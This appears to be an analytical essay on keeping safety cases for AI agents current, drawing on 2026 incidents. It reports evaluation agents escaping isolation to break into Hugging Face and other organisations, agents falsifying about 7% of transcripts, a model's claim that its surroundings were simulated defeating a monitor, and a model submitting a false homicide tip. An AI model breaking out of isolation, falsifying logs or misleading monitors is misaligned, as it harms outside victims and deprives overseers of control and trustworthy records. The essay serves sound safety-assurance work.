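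The company's record of clean use also loses value when the agent is replaced by a new version. By 1 April the agent might have completed 5,000 real tasks without a destructive change. A pessimistic calculation that starts from 83% confidence in the safety case then gives at least a 95% chance of completing the remaining 5,000 cleanly. If the first 5,000 tasks are no evidence about the new version, the figure returns to 83%, provided the company has repeated its checks and is as confident as it was in January. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the new version behaves like the old one in the ways that matter, the figure is about 89%.

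### Keeping the case up to date

Engineers can prepare for such changes by writing down in advance how much confidence each piece of evidence will justify. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) note in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that an assurance case is valid only at a particular time. Under each doubt, they list the evidence engineers already have and the evidence still expected, which they mark as unavailable. Rules then state how confident someone can be that a given combination of evidence resolves the doubt, on a scale of unknown, low, moderate and high.

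The simplest example is a doubt about whether a sorting program contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it doesn't, and the case stays at that level until somebody adds a mathematical proof, which raises confidence to high.

They designed the pattern mainly for evidence that has yet to arrive, though they also allow for field reports that make a doubt more credible. For an AI agent, the company could also use it to plan for losing evidence. Suppose it decides in January that replaying tasks with a working password to a test database gives low confidence that the agent is safe with live passwords, and that 300 closely monitored real tasks raise this to moderate. When the new version arrives in April, both pieces of evidence become unavailable and confidence returns to unknown. The company benefits from settling this before 40 engineers depend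 on the agent and nobody wants to switch it off.

Diemert and colleagues illustrated the pattern on part of an argument about air traffic control, drawing on experience with a real system in Canada. Controllers give each aircraft a code, and if two aircraft share one, the software might show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. In the example, nobody has yet analysed whether the simulations cover the known hazardous scenarios. This leaves low confidence that the simulations were broad enough, which prevents high confidence that the system detects duplicate codes in time. The example shows that engineers can write a case this way, but it does not show whether two engineers would write the same rules, or whether claims marked "high" turn out true more often than claims marked "moderate".

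Diemert's doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), describes a method called Certus, in which engineers express confidence in ordinary phrases, such as "very high belief". A small programming language combines these phrases, from lower claims up to the higher claims they support. Belief in a claim can depend on whether a piece of evidence exists and on live measurements from the system. For example, the company could have high belief that its engineers read each command before approving it, and specify that this belief drops to low if the typical approval starts to take less than three seconds. Users set criteria for deployment before they assess the challenges to a case, and criteria for continued operation afterwards.

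Diemert evaluated Certus with four analyses and a case study, which examined how belief spreads through an argument, how much the result changes with the inputs, what kinds of reasoning the language can express, how the method scales, and whether it suits cases that change. A trustworthy method needs these properties, but it could have them and still give too much confidence.

Both methods need a trigger, either a date or an event, that prompts people to look at the case again. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers in an early version and found that they typically planned evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. A fixed schedule suits slow changes that no single event would reveal, such as a gradual shift in the mix of tasks. An event trigger suits a new model version or a planted change that went undetected. METR also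 wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. How well triggers work is less clear, but the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence.

### Two failures of isolation

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had assumed its test set-up guaranteed that agents could reach the open internet only through approved channels and that agents on separate tasks could not contact each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents did contact each other and about 700 took part in the attack.

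OpenAI had "tested and validated" the isolated environment, but the assumption that its controls would hold against these models was false, because the models found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's technical report explains that the controls balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The second row of the company's table depends on a similar assumption. The database's rule applies to any model, but it will hold against the new version only if that version is no better at finding a flaw in the database software.

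The evaluation's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. Agents with impossible tasks kept trying more extreme approaches.

There were several signs of trouble, three of them before the break-in:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
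|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning, which responders traced to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage | OpenAI removed their access and added protections; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
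| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |

The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced an attack. People saw the events that should have reopened the question of isolation, but there was no rule that such an event stops the test until a named person has dealt with the doubt. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

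OpenAI has since added stricter isolation and continually uses its own models to attack it. It also requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it had used the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well the monitor would detect other kinds.

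METR did not check these improvements, which were outside the scope of its investigation. It found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is another reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

Anthropic's failed assumption was simpler. It thought Claude models had no internet access during hacking evaluations built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told the models so, but a misconfiguration left the access open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had known about.

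After OpenAI announced an incident on 21 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own runs on 23 July. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs. The two victims it could reach at first had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found an earlier break-in, which showed that the assumption had failed at least once six months before anyone checked it. A smaller review could easily have missed the problem. If break-ins occurred independently at a rate of six in 141,006 runs, a sample of 3,000 would have contained none 88% of the time.

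Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now expects partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge has a solution, and monitor runs live. It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions, which still apply when an assumption about the environment turns out to be wrong. For example, they should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

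Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and took some encouragement from its newest model, which had stopped when it realised that its target was real. In September Anthropic reported that the model stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed based on what they wrote.

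The later analysis also exposed a weakness in the monitoring system described in Anthropic's August risk report. When Anthropic tested part of that system on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Without access to the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic says its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" these incidents but now cover them, and that other gaps probably remain.

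OpenAI built controls to prevent uncontrolled network activity, so it had clearly recognised the risk. It is unclear whether either company had published the more specific doubt that its test set-up might fail to isolate the agents.

### A list of forbidden actions with a gap

On 18 July another Anthropic test went wrong, without any break-in. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

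According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give personal details, buy things or make destructive submissions, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The ban on destructive submissions arguably covered a false murder tip, but it depended on the model's idea of "destructive", so it had the same weakness as a safety claim that doesn't define the harm.

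The tip went to a spam folder, and the police did not investigate it. Anthropic discovered it in its test logs only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Earlier that month, Anthropic had reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts, many from tests unrelated to hacking, found no other case as severe as the four break-ins. This may still be true, since a tip in a spam folder is less serious than a break-in, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic had found no other incidents of any kind.

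A list of permitted actions would have avoided this gap. If the model had been allowed only to read pages and follow links, nobody would have needed to think of police forms. The coding-agent company did something similar by giving the agent an account that can only read and add customer records. Such a list can still permit harm, because an agent could fill the database with false records, but the company has far fewer actions to examine. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic chose a broader restriction, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

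### The risk of hindsight

Before these incidents, whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been one doubt among many, though in hindsight it seems obvious that somebody should have asked. The engineers who studied CERN's protection system listed 105 doubts. Suppose the coding-agent company has 200 open doubts, each with an independent 1% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is then 87%. If a true one causes an accident, people will ask why nobody dealt with it, but nothing set it apart from the other 199 beforehand. Checking all 200 at half a day each would take 100 working days.

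The company could reasonably have prioritized some doubts without hindsight. An engineer can find out in minutes whether a test machine can open a public web page, and the damage could be severe if it can. Anthropic's misconfiguration was of this kind. OpenAI's failure was harder to prevent by listing doubts, because OpenAI had tested its environment and the agents used flaws nobody knew about. Its better opportunity was to act on the warnings in May and June.

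The incidents can't show whether listing defeaters works better than adding up favourable results, because nobody compared teams that used the two methods. Public incidents are also a biased sample, mainly of cases where the search failed. When engineers list a doubt and resolve it in time, no incident follows and usually nobody publishes a report. The company can collect better evidence from its own work by dating each doubt it records and noting, after every incident or near miss, whether the cause was already on the list.
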